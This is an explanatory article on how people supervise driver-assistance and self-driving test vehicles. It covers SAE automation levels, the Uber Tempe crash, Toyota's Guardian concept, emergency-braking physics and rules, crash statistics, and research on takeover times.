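# Human supervision in driver-assistance systems and in self-driving test vehicles

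## Who drives, who watches and who corrects

A person supervising vehicle automation watches a machine drive and corrects its errors, whereas crash-avoidance technology corrects the errors of a person who is driving. Both arrangements are common on public roads, sometimes in the same car, and everyday terms such as "driver assistance" and "self-driving" don't clearly distinguish them.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane just past a bend. In one car, the driver has glanced down at the radio. The car's forward sensors detect the van, and when the gap closes and the driver still hasn't braked, the car brakes by itself. In another car, software controls the steering and speed, but it misclassifies the van as a roadside object and does not slow down. The person in the driver's seat has to notice that the car should be slowing down but isn't, and press the brake pedal.

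In the same van, possibly with the same sensors, a person may drive with the machine ready to intervene, or watch, perhaps for hours, while the machine drives and be ready to take over. Companies that test self-driving cars pay trained people to do the second job, and owners of many consumer cars now have a very similar one.

### The driving task and the SAE levels

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), is the usual reference for who does what. It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and using lights, signals and the horn. It excludes deciding where and when to go. Watching and responding matter most for supervision, because a system can keep a car in its lane and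 at a steady distance from the car ahead while a person still has to notice a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic aside.

SAE then defines six levels by how much of this task a system performs on a sustained basis:

- **Level 0:** the person does all the driving, even if the car can warn or briefly intervene.
- **Level 1:** the system controls either the steering or the speed, and the person does the rest and supervises.
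- **Level 2 (partial automation):** the system controls both steering and speed, while the person must watch the road, respond to hazards and supervise the system.
- **Level 3:** the system performs the whole task and the person may look away, but must answer a takeover request, an alert that tells the person to resume driving. SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert.
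- **Level 4:** the system performs the whole task within set conditions and also copes with its own breakdowns, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. Anyone aboard is a passenger.
- **Level 5:** the same, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage.

A system at Level 3, 4 or 5 is an automated driving system, or ADS.

The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, so a car with that feature alone is Level 0. A car with only old-fashioned cruise control, which holds a speed but does not react to traffic, is also Level 0.

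An older American scheme, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, had five levels and drew the line elsewhere, placing both automatic braking and cruise control at Level 1. Trimble, Bishop and colleagues (2014) used this scheme in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* and described the driver's role as shifting from primary control to supervisory control as the level rises. Under SAE's definitions, that holds only up to Level 2, because a Level 3 user need not supervise and a Level 4 passenger may sleep. At Level 2, the person hands over the steering and pedals but still does all of the watching, so it is misleading to think of human effort as falling a little with each level. SAE also warns against reading the numbers as ranks. It does not treat Level 4 as "better" than Level 2, and it does not allow fractional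 levels such as 2.5.

The level also applies to a feature rather than the whole car. One vehicle might offer Level 2 on the highway, Level 3 in traffic jams and Level 4 in a car park, and the person's duties change each time a different feature engages.

### The operational design domain

A level number means little without the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build than such a shuttle.

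The domain can also add to the supervisor's work. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver has to judge whether the conditions suit the system, whereas SAE expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems to detect and enforce their own limits.

The test cars that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018 fell somewhere in between. One of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe that March. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the car's limits in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software would engage only on routes that Uber had mapped. Uber also capped the speed at 45 mph, kept the cars off highways and ruled out heavy rain and snow, though it allowed testing at night. The person in the driver's seat was responsible for following the weather restrictions.

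### A level describes the intended design

The NTSB wrote that the "intent" of Uber's system was Level 4. If the system is treated as Level 4, the person in the driver's seat would be a passenger under SAE's table of roles. But Uber required that person, in its procedures, to monitor the road and the system, keep both hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency.

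Manufacturers assign a feature's SAE level according to what they intend the finished product to do. SAE International holds that levels are not measured because no practical set of tests could establish them conclusively. Under its standard, it is incorrect to classify a Level 4 design as Level 2 merely because a test driver has to supervise it on the road.

Engineers need a stable name for the system they are building, so it makes sense for them to label a test car by the level of automation it is meant to reach. But the label is a poor guide to what anyone in the car is doing today. A safety driver in a Level 4 prototype, whose job the company hopes to eliminate, has almost the same instructions as an owner using a Level 2 feature: watch the road, watch the system and step in when necessary.

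Drivers using Level 2 systems and safety drivers in test vehicles have different shares of the driving task, though this is not apparent from their instructions. A Level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some events, and by design the driver always handles the rest. Uber intended its system to handle everything on its route, so the safety driver had to handle whatever the system got wrong, which nobody could list in advance.

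### One name for two opposite roles

The NTSB defines an advanced driver assistance system as one that helps a driver perform the driving task, and lists four kinds of help: keeping the vehicle stable, controlling speed and following distance, keeping the car in its lane, and preventing collisions or making them less severe. The term covers Levels 0, 1 and 2, and the driver remains responsible at all of them. An automated driving system (ADS) controls every aspect of the driving task, though it may do so only for a limited time or in a limited area.

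The definition serves the NTSB's purpose, which was to separate Uber's test car from cars sold to the public. But it groups emergency braking with lane-centring, although the driver has a different role in each. Emergency braking is a backup for the driver, so it may still help if the driver daydreams. Lane-centring relies on the driver as its backup, and nothing else checks it when the driver's attention drifts.

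SAE International rejects the term as "too broad and imprecise" for a technical document, although its own official name for Level 1 is "Driver Assistance". Its classification of features by how they operate is more helpful. Some features inform or warn the driver, some act briefly to avoid a crash, and some automate part or all of the driving continuously. Only the continuous features get a level above 0, because only they change the driver's role.

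*Considering human/machine interactions* by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous vehicles, mentions truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3 and had lapses of attention as a result. They behaved as if the system would alert them when they needed to take over, but drivers cannot rely on a Level 2 system to do that.

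The table sets out four arrangements by role. "Backup" means whoever or whatever should catch the error of the one driving.

| Arrangement | Who drives | Who detects errors | What happens if the backup fails | Training of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-avoidance system | The person | The system, for the kinds of danger it covers | The driver's error runs its course, as it would in a car without the system | An ordinary driving licence |
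| Partial automation (Level 2) | The system steers and controls speed; the person handles hazards | The person | The system's error runs its course, unless a crash-avoidance system in the same car reacts | An ordinary driving licence and the owner's manual |
| ADS with a safety driver | The ADS | The safety driver | The ADS's error runs its course, unless a separate crash-avoidance system is active | The testing company's own course and procedures |
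| Driverless ADS | The ADS | The ADS, which monitors itself | An error that the ADS does not recognise goes uncorrected; if the ADS breaks down completely, the car may still be able to stop in its lane | None, since everyone aboard is a passenger |

The first two arrangements can operate together. A driver may supervise lane-centring, serving as its backup, while emergency braking backs up both. SAE allows for crash-avoidance features in cars at any level, but emergency braking covers only certain kinds of collision.

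A failure of the backup is less serious in the first row than in the others. An emergency-braking system that misses the van leaves the driver no worse off than drivers were before such systems existed, provided the driver has not come to rely on it. In the second and third rows, often only the person can prevent a machine's mistake from causing a crash. Bloomfield and colleagues call the safety driver the last layer of defence against the vehicle's errors.

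The roles in the second and third rows require nearly the same vigilance, yet the last column shows that the safety driver gets a course and an employer's rules while the owner gets a manual. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether an average driver can reasonably be expected to stay vigilant while the car does most of the driving, and whether research on human performance supports a design that assumes they can. One could ask the same about trained safety drivers. Training may help people recognise a failure and respond to it well, but it is less obvious that it keeps them watching the road when nothing is happening.

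A driverless ADS has no such person, although people may still help it remotely. A remote assistant can tell a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag, or draw it a path around roadworks. Under SAE's definition, remote assistants do not drive but give information or advice when the system meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS would not request help with an error of its own that it failed to detect.

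### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota named the two design aims Guardian and Chauffeur. Toyota (2017) described a research platform on which its engineers were testing both with one set of sensors and cameras. Under Guardian, the human drives while the automated system runs in parallel, monitors for potential crashes and intervenes when needed. The Toyota Research Institute describes Chauffeur as the company's version of Levels 4 and 5, in which all the occupants are passengers. Toyota's Irish site says it is for people who cannot drive or choose not to.

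At the CES trade show in 2019, Toyota said Guardian would leave the driver in control at all times except when the system anticipates or identifies an impending incident, and even then it would coordinate its response with what the driver is doing. Toyota calls this blended envelope control and took the idea from fighter jets. When the pilot moves the stick, a flight-control system translates the pilot's intent, thousands of times a second, into movements that keep the aircraft stable and inside a safe envelope. Toyota considers this harder to do in a car, because a car's safe envelope depends both on how the vehicle handles and on how well it perceives and predicts everything around it.

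Toyota offered little evidence of how well Guardian worked, so its announcement is more useful as a record of what the company wanted to build. The evidence came from a single crash. One of Toyota's test cars, with a person driving and the automation disabled, had been in the middle of a three-car crash on a California interstate in which no one was hurt. Engineers later rebuilt the crash in simulation and then on a test track, with a soft dummy in place of another vehicle, and found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way. Toyota claimed only that a future Guardian could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

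Gill Pratt, the institute's chief executive, described this way of thinking to Gardner Web, a trade publisher, as "a perpendicular axis to the levels". The phrase fits because Toyota's pair of names describes who corrects whom, whereas SAE's levels describe how much of the driving the machine does. A Guardian able to accelerate out of a developing crash would presumably need much of the perception and prediction of an ADS, yet it would still count as Level 0 if it acted only in emergencies.

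According to Toyota's page about Pratt, Chauffeur's goal is a vehicle that drives "ultimately without human oversight". The word "ultimately" allows for a long period in which someone must oversee the vehicle, and during that period a developer needs safety drivers. Guardian does not need them, because the person never stops driving. Toyota also planned to fit Guardian as standard on the e-Palette, its vehicle for commercial mobility fleets, as a second check on whichever company's self-driving system the buyer installed. Guardian's software would then do the safety driver's job of correcting that system.

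## How a car catches a driver's error

Few cars on sale have a system as ambitious as Toyota's Guardian, but most new ones have a simpler one, automatic emergency braking. When a crash looks imminent, the system has a second or two to determine that the driver has made a mistake, without information about what the driver is about to do.

### From detection to braking

The car must first detect the van stopped just past the bend, using its forward camera, its radar or both. Radar measures the distance to whatever reflects its signal and, from the change in frequency, how fast the gap is closing. It is poor at detecting shape, so it may not distinguish the strong echo of a steel plate lying on the road from that of a vehicle. A camera captures shape well but has to estimate distance, and it needs light.

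The software then classifies the object as a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist or something harmless. The class helps predict what the object is likely to do next. A parked van will probably stay where it is, while a pedestrian can stop or turn within a step. Clothing can interfere with classification. In night tests published in 2025 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, two of three cars often failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips, which make a person easier for human drivers to see.

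The software then predicts the object's path and the car's own, which it projects from the car's speed and rate of turn. Just before a bend, the car is still travelling straight, so its projected path runs into whatever stands on the outside of the curve, and the van may not yet appear to be in the way. Pedestrians are also hard to predict. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 1.4 metres each second, so a small change of pace determines whether she is in front of the car or clear of it two seconds later.

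If the paths cross, the software computes the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h is two seconds from hitting a stopped van 28 metres ahead. When a car follows another at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, however short the gap, so the software also has to allow for the car in front braking.

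When a collision is close, the system warns the driver. The US standard, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations), requires a sound of at least 800 Hz, pulsing 6 to 12 times a second and 15 to 30 decibels louder than the noise in the cabin, along with a steady red symbol close to the driver's line of sight. The car must also turn down the music. Some designers want to time the warning based on where the driver is looking, which requires a camera inside the car.

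If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, many systems add force.

UN Regulation 152, the international rule for emergency braking in cars, requires that a driver be able to override the system at any time through a conscious action. The original text (hosted by MarkLines, an automotive information service) gives steering and kick-down (pressing the accelerator hard to the floor) as examples.

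Lane-departure correction follows the same sequence but measures something different. A camera tracks the lane markings, and the software estimates when the car will reach the line by dividing its distance from the line by its sideways speed. A car half a metre from the line and drifting at half a metre per second will reach it in one second. The system sounds a tone or shakes the steering wheel, then steers gently back or brakes the wheels on one side. It normally doesn't respond if the driver has signalled, and the driver can overpower it by hand. Unlike lane-centring, it does nothing while the car is well inside its lane, so the driver has to keep steering.

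Lane systems annoy drivers more than emergency braking does because crossing a line is often harmless. In a study published in 2018, IIHS researchers checked cars at dealers' service departments and found lane systems switched on in only about half of them, while front crash prevention was on in more than nine out of ten.

### The last moment to brake

There is a point after which no amount of braking will keep the car from hitting the van. It follows from school physics. A car closing at speed *v* and braking at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of

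*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. The distance to the obstacle is also the speed multiplied by the time to collision, *T*. Setting the two equal gives *vT* = *v*²/(2*a*), and so

*T* = *v* / (2*a*).

Hard braking on a dry road decelerates a car at about 7 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the last moment to brake and avoid a collision is 13.9/(2 × 7), or about 1.0 second, before the car would hit the van, which is then 14 metres away. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the last moment is about 1.4 seconds before impact, at 29 metres.

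These figures ignore the time the brakes take to build pressure, which a real system has to add. They also depend heavily on grip. On snow that allows a deceleration of only 2 m/s², the last moment to start braking at 50 km/h comes three and a half seconds before impact, and a system that assumes a dry road will brake far too late.

Braking too late to avoid a crash still makes it less severe. A car at 50 km/h that starts braking half a second before hitting a van has half the distance it needs to stop, so it loses half its kinetic energy and hits at about 35 km/h. The same reduction in speed can save a pedestrian's life.

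### Why the system waits

Most collisions that a car predicts four seconds ahead would not happen even without automatic braking, because the driver has seen the vehicle ahead and is about to brake, or that vehicle is about to pull away. A car that braked for every prediction at that point would avoid nearly all collisions, but drivers would hate the unnecessary braking.

Another reason to wait is that the driver may be about to steer around the van. Moving a car sideways takes roughly the same time at any speed, while braking takes longer at higher speeds. If the tyres can push the car sideways at 5 m/s², a shift of two metres takes about 0.9 seconds, ignoring the time needed to straighten up again. At 45 mph, a driver who means to steer around the van can therefore act later than one who means to stop, and a system that brakes at 1.4 seconds may interrupt a driver who has the situation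 under control. If the system waits until swerving is also impossible, it will often brake too late to prevent the crash.

The deeper difficulty is that real emergencies are so rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems*, used Bayes' rule to work out how often an alarm would be true:

P(danger | alarm) = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

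Here *p* is the share of situations that are dangerous, *H* is the chance that the system raises an alarm in a dangerous situation, and *F* is the chance that it raises one in a safe situation.

Suppose one situation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the system catches 99% of the dangerous situations but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 safe ones. In ten million situations, it will catch 99 of the 100 dangers and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be true.

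Catching all 100 of every 100 dangers, rather than 99, would barely change that figure, which depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be true, *F* would have to equal *pH*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.0000099, or one false alarm in about 100,000 safe situations. That is about a hundredth of the false-alarm rate in the example, which already sounds low.

If the car waits before intervening, a larger share of its interventions will be justified, even with the same sensors, because waiting raises *p*. Most drivers who were going to brake for the van have done so by the time it is a second away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in a hundred of the remaining situations is truly dangerous. With *H* and *F* as before, about 91% of interventions would then be justified. A designer might therefore let the car warn early but brake late, since a needless beep irritates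 the driver but a needless stop on a motorway may cause a crash.

### What regulators require

UN Regulation 152 covers passenger cars (class M1) and light goods vehicles (N1), according to *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), the EU's official Spanish text of the rule from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts these vehicle rules. The regulation began as an "if-fitted" rule, which sets a standard for cars that have emergency braking without requiring manufacturers to fit it. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to have emergency braking that responds to vehicles ahead.

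The regulation requires braking of at least 5 m/s² and covers speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. In the tests, cars approach stationary and moving vehicles, pedestrians and, under later amendments, bicycles. A passenger car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to roughly 40 km/h, and above that it only has to reduce the impact speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, the first series of amendments tightened the pedestrian test by lowering the maximum impact speed to the limit already set for collisions between cars.

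According to the regulation's introduction, no system can perform in all conditions, but false warnings and false braking should not be so frequent that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. An appendix describes situations that should not trigger the system, such as turning at a junction in front of an oncoming vehicle that has stopped, or rounding a bend with a stationary object just beyond the guard rail. Regulators revised that appendix in 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. In January 2026, after a meeting on making the systems more reliable, Germany and Japan proposed a new group to revise the whole regulation, in a paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS* (2026). The UN's vehicle-rules forum endorsed the group that March.

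The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, is much stricter. It applies to new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Warning and braking must work from just above 10 km/h up to 145 km/h (90 mph) for vehicles ahead, and up to 73 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians. A vehicle fails a track test if it makes any contact.

| What is ahead of the test car | Test car's speed | Light | Does the test driver brake? |
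|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h | Day | No |
| Stopped car | 70–100 km/h | Day | Yes |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | Day | No |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 70–100 km/h | Day | Yes |
| Car 12–40 m in front that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Day | Tested both ways |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark | No |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day | No |
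| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day | No |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark | No |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark | No |

Carmakers object most loudly to the highest test speed. They have asked a court to overturn the rule, and The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports their complaint that it is unrealistic to require cars to stop without contact from 62 mph (100 km/h). In the test at that speed, however, equipment presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. Stopping at that rate from 100 km/h takes almost 100 metres, or three and a half seconds of travel at the original speed. The system therefore has to add braking of its own unless the warning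 comes more than about four and a half seconds before impact. With no braking from the driver, the car has to avoid the collision only from speeds up to 80 km/h.

The hardest case may be the child who walks out from behind parked cars. With the parked cars at their closest permitted distance, a dummy walking at 5 km/h comes into view about a second and a half before it reaches the middle of the car's path. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² must start braking a second before it would hit the dummy. The system has about half a second to recognise a child and get the brakes working, or slightly longer if the tyres allow harder braking, as they may on the dry test surface.

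Standard 127 also has two tests for false activation, both by day at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 metres by 3.7 metres and 25 mm thick. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more of braking to any the driver applies.

These tests are useful for checking two situations known to cause false alarms, but they can't establish that false alarms are rare. If a system makes no errors in *n* runs, the usual statistical rule puts its true error rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 30%. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs, which only driving on public roads could supply. The tests also avoid rain, fog, debris and a low sun ahead, which are some of the conditions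 where it would be most useful to know how the sensors behave.

### The American rule in late 2026

Carmakers do not have to comply with Standard 127 yet. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's account, describes how the rule stalled. Congress ordered a rule in 2021. NHTSA issued one in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. It forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers petitioned for changes. NHTSA's reply, printed in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test and rejected most of the other requests. The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next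 month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although the headline on NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also fears that manufacturers will be unable to certify some cars in time and so unable to sell them, according to the notice as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.

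CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The test results can support either side. The rule would achieve little if cars already met the standard, and falling short in 2025 does not show that carmakers need until 2031 to meet it. NHTSA has at least asked for data on false braking, which is needed to weigh the rule's benefits against its drawbacks.

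### What happens to crashes

Automatic emergency braking has a good record of preventing front-to-rear crashes. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, compared police-reported crashes in 22 states for cars that had the systems and the same models without them. Cars with a warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars with both warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. Automatic braking, unlike a warning, does not rely on the driver to react.

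Optional equipment complicates such comparisons, since people who pay extra for safety features may drive more carefully. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, tries to correct for this by comparing crashes that the system might prevent with crashes it could not affect, such as being hit from behind. People who drive more will have more of both. Its 2025 analysis covered about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in the oldest models and by 52% in the newest. Two independent methods therefore give an estimate of about half, and the systems seem to be improving slowly.

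Results for pedestrians are weaker. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among vehicles with pedestrian detection. PARTS found a reduction of only 9%, but it also counted cyclists and other people outside vehicles, so the figures measure slightly different things. I would not put much weight on either alone.

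Cicchino found reductions of about a third in daylight and on lit roads after dark, but no detectable benefit on unlit roads at night or where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. The lack of benefit on unlit roads is troubling because about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Standard 127's dark tests, at light levels of 0.2 lux or below, address this weakness, and the 2025 models' trouble in low light suggests that it persists.

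*Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) reported an 11% fall in single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes, the types relevant to lane departures. That figure probably understates what a system could do if left on, because so many drivers turn theirs off.

### Why the driver needs no training

The owner of a car with emergency braking does not need training to supervise it, because an attentive driver already watches for and responds to hazards, including those the system misses.

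Emergency braking can also back up a self-driving system. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection from its test cars by switching off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Volvo later simulated how its systems would have handled the Tempe crash.

Unwanted braking is an exception, because the car makes the error and the driver must recognise and override it within a second or so, which is the job emergency braking was supposed to spare people. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way, and in 2024 it widened the inquiry to about three million vehicles. The 278 complaints amount to about one per 6,000 cars, but most people who experience a false stop presumably never report it.

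False braking can have serious consequences in a truck. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* recounts how a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made Carrie Moore's truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median. The magazine belongs to a truckers' association that opposes a mandate, so it is likely to choose vivid cases. However, NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints, and Land Line notes that some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. A heavy truck is harder to control than a car in such a stop, and the complaints don't measure how often cars brake falsely.

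Reducing false activations is the designer's job, because training every owner to deal with them would be a poor remedy. An unexpected stop may be over before the driver has worked out what is happening, and drivers who learn to press the accelerator whenever the car brakes by itself will sometimes do so in front of a real pedestrian.

Reliance on the system is a subtler problem, because it undermines the assumption that the driver is attentive. *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018), a survey for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, found that about a quarter of owners with blind-spot monitoring were comfortable relying on it without checking over their shoulder. The answers are self-reported, and blind-spot monitoring gives information constantly, whereas emergency braking acts so seldom that drivers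 have little chance to get used to it.

The crash studies count crashes among ordinary owners, including any who have grown careless, so the drop of about half in front-to-rear crashes already reflects any carelessness. If a system prevents half of the crashes that dangerous errors would cause, reliance on it would have to double the number of those errors to cancel the benefit, and there is no sign in the data of an effect that large.

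The IIHS results, however, give drivers no reason to expect help with pedestrians on unlit roads at night. Standard 127 will require a dashboard light when the system detects a malfunction, including a blocked sensor, or reduces its performance below the required level. The light will not come on when a working system fails to detect a person in dark clothing.

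## How a person catches a machine's error, and why attention fails

Automatic emergency braking backs up someone who is already driving. A person supervising a machine may not have touched the wheel or pedals for an hour, and then has to start driving again within seconds, often without an alert. The best-known cause of failure is looking away from the road, but people also fail while looking straight at the obstacle.

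### The steps of a takeover

Suppose again that a van has stopped just past a bend and the driving software has misclassified it. To catch the error, the person in the driver's seat must first be watching the road. The operator of Uber's car in Tempe spent most of the last few seconds before the crash looking down, which left her almost no time to react.

To notice an error, a supervisor needs to watch the car and also have an expectation of what it should do and when. A system that works properly drives towards a stopped van just as a faulty one does, until it starts to brake. The supervisor may know from experience that this car usually begins to slow about four seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle. The owner of a new car does not yet have this knowledge, and a software update can make it obsolete.

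She then has to notice that the car isn't doing what she expected. A sudden swerve is easy to notice because she feels it, but a failure to brake is harder because the car keeps going as before.

The driver also has to decide that the machine will not recover by itself. If it has braked late a hundred times and always stopped, she can reasonably expect it to stop again. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that safety drivers learn how rarely they need to intervene, and so may mistake signs of danger for false alarms.

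She moves her hands and feet only after that. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and understanding the prompt, especially when the arms had far to travel. Last, she has to choose the right manoeuvre. Braking is usually enough for the van, but a car drifting towards oncoming traffic needs steering, and a driver who hasn't checked the mirrors for twenty minutes doesn't know whether the next lane is free.

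A person driving by hand hardly experiences these as separate steps, because she is already slowing as she rounds the bend. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that most drivers responded proactively to hazards when they were driving. When they were supervising a hands-off Level 2 system, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and with less time to collision left. It is less clear whether they were also slower to look. When a pedestrian approached from the left, how soon drivers looked differed between the two roles in only one of two versions of the event, and the researchers thought that chance might explain the difference. In that case, at least, most of the delay probably came after the driver had seen the pedestrian.

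### The cost of waiting to see

A person who receives a takeover request knows that the machine will not deal with the problem, so she does not have to notice the problem herself and has little left to decide.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses "silent failure" for a failure that comes without any alert. This can happen when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit it cannot detect, or misses or misclassifies an object. The supervisor then has to work out unaided that she needs to intervene, which leaves her less time to brake.

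Say the car is *T* seconds from the van at the moment when it should have started to slow. The supervisor can still stop short of the van if

time to notice + time spent waiting + time to reach the brake ≤ *T* − *v*/(2*a*)

where *v*/(2*a*) is the last moment to brake, as for emergency braking. Suppose that *T* is 4 seconds, that she notices the missing deceleration after half a second, and that she needs 0.8 seconds to get the brakes working. At 100 km/h, with hard braking at 7 m/s², the last moment comes about 2.0 seconds before impact. If she acts as soon as she notices, she has 2.7 seconds left and stops in time. If she gives the car one more second to react, she has 1.7 seconds left and hits the van at about 38 km/h. At 50 km/h, where the last moment comes 1.0 second before impact, she could have afforded to wait.

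Waiting is reasonable because the machine usually does brake. A supervisor who pre-empts it every time will brake needlessly in front of other traffic and, in a test car, prevent the engineers from seeing what the software would have done. The designer of an emergency-braking system also has to choose between waiting and braking, but can use the sensor data. The supervisor usually has to infer what the software has detected from how the car moves.

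### What takeover-time studies measure

Researchers have mostly studied the easier case, in which an alert prompts the driver. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the interval between a takeover request or a critical event on the road and the driver braking, steering or pressing a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

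That mean combines situations that differed in urgency. Across the studies, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and most of them saw no reason to hurry. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver had little time.

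When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, drivers who received a takeover request responded 0.58 seconds sooner on average than drivers who did not. Across all 520 averages, the 34 from takeovers without a request were shorter, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75 seconds for takeovers with one. That gap is more likely due to other differences between the experiments than to requests slowing drivers down. Studies of higher automation levels tended to include a request, but they also tended to give drivers more time and something else to do.

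The table gives this and other within-study comparisons from Zhang and colleagues. The last three rest on five or fewer studies each.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s longer |
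| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s longer |
| A request by sound instead of by a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |
| A takeover that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s shorter |

People handle a takeover better when they have done one before, so most of this research overstates how well drivers would respond in everyday supervision. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of their responses came after practice. An owner whose car makes its first serious error after six months has had no such practice.

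Average response times also hide the drivers who matter most, those who respond very late or not at all. Drivers who never responded are left out of the average because they have no response time to record. Very late responses can be hidden too. Two groups can share a mean of 2.7 seconds when everyone in one group takes about that long, while in the other 95 people out of 100 take 2 seconds and five take 16. Only the second group would have many crashes. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer averages also had more spread, but they warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget.

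*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a later systematic review, covers the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. It credits Zhang and colleagues with finding that longer time budgets lead to slower but better takeovers. However, Zhang and colleagues measured only speed and took the claim about quality from an earlier review of eleven studies. That review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully.

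Five of the 129 studies took place in a real car. Simulator quality made no significant difference in the statistical model, but the researchers had grouped those five with the 40 studies in moving-base simulators, so this result is weak evidence about real roads. People may respond less urgently in a simulator than on a real road because nothing can hurt them, or more quickly because they know that an experimenter has probably planned an event for the next half-hour.

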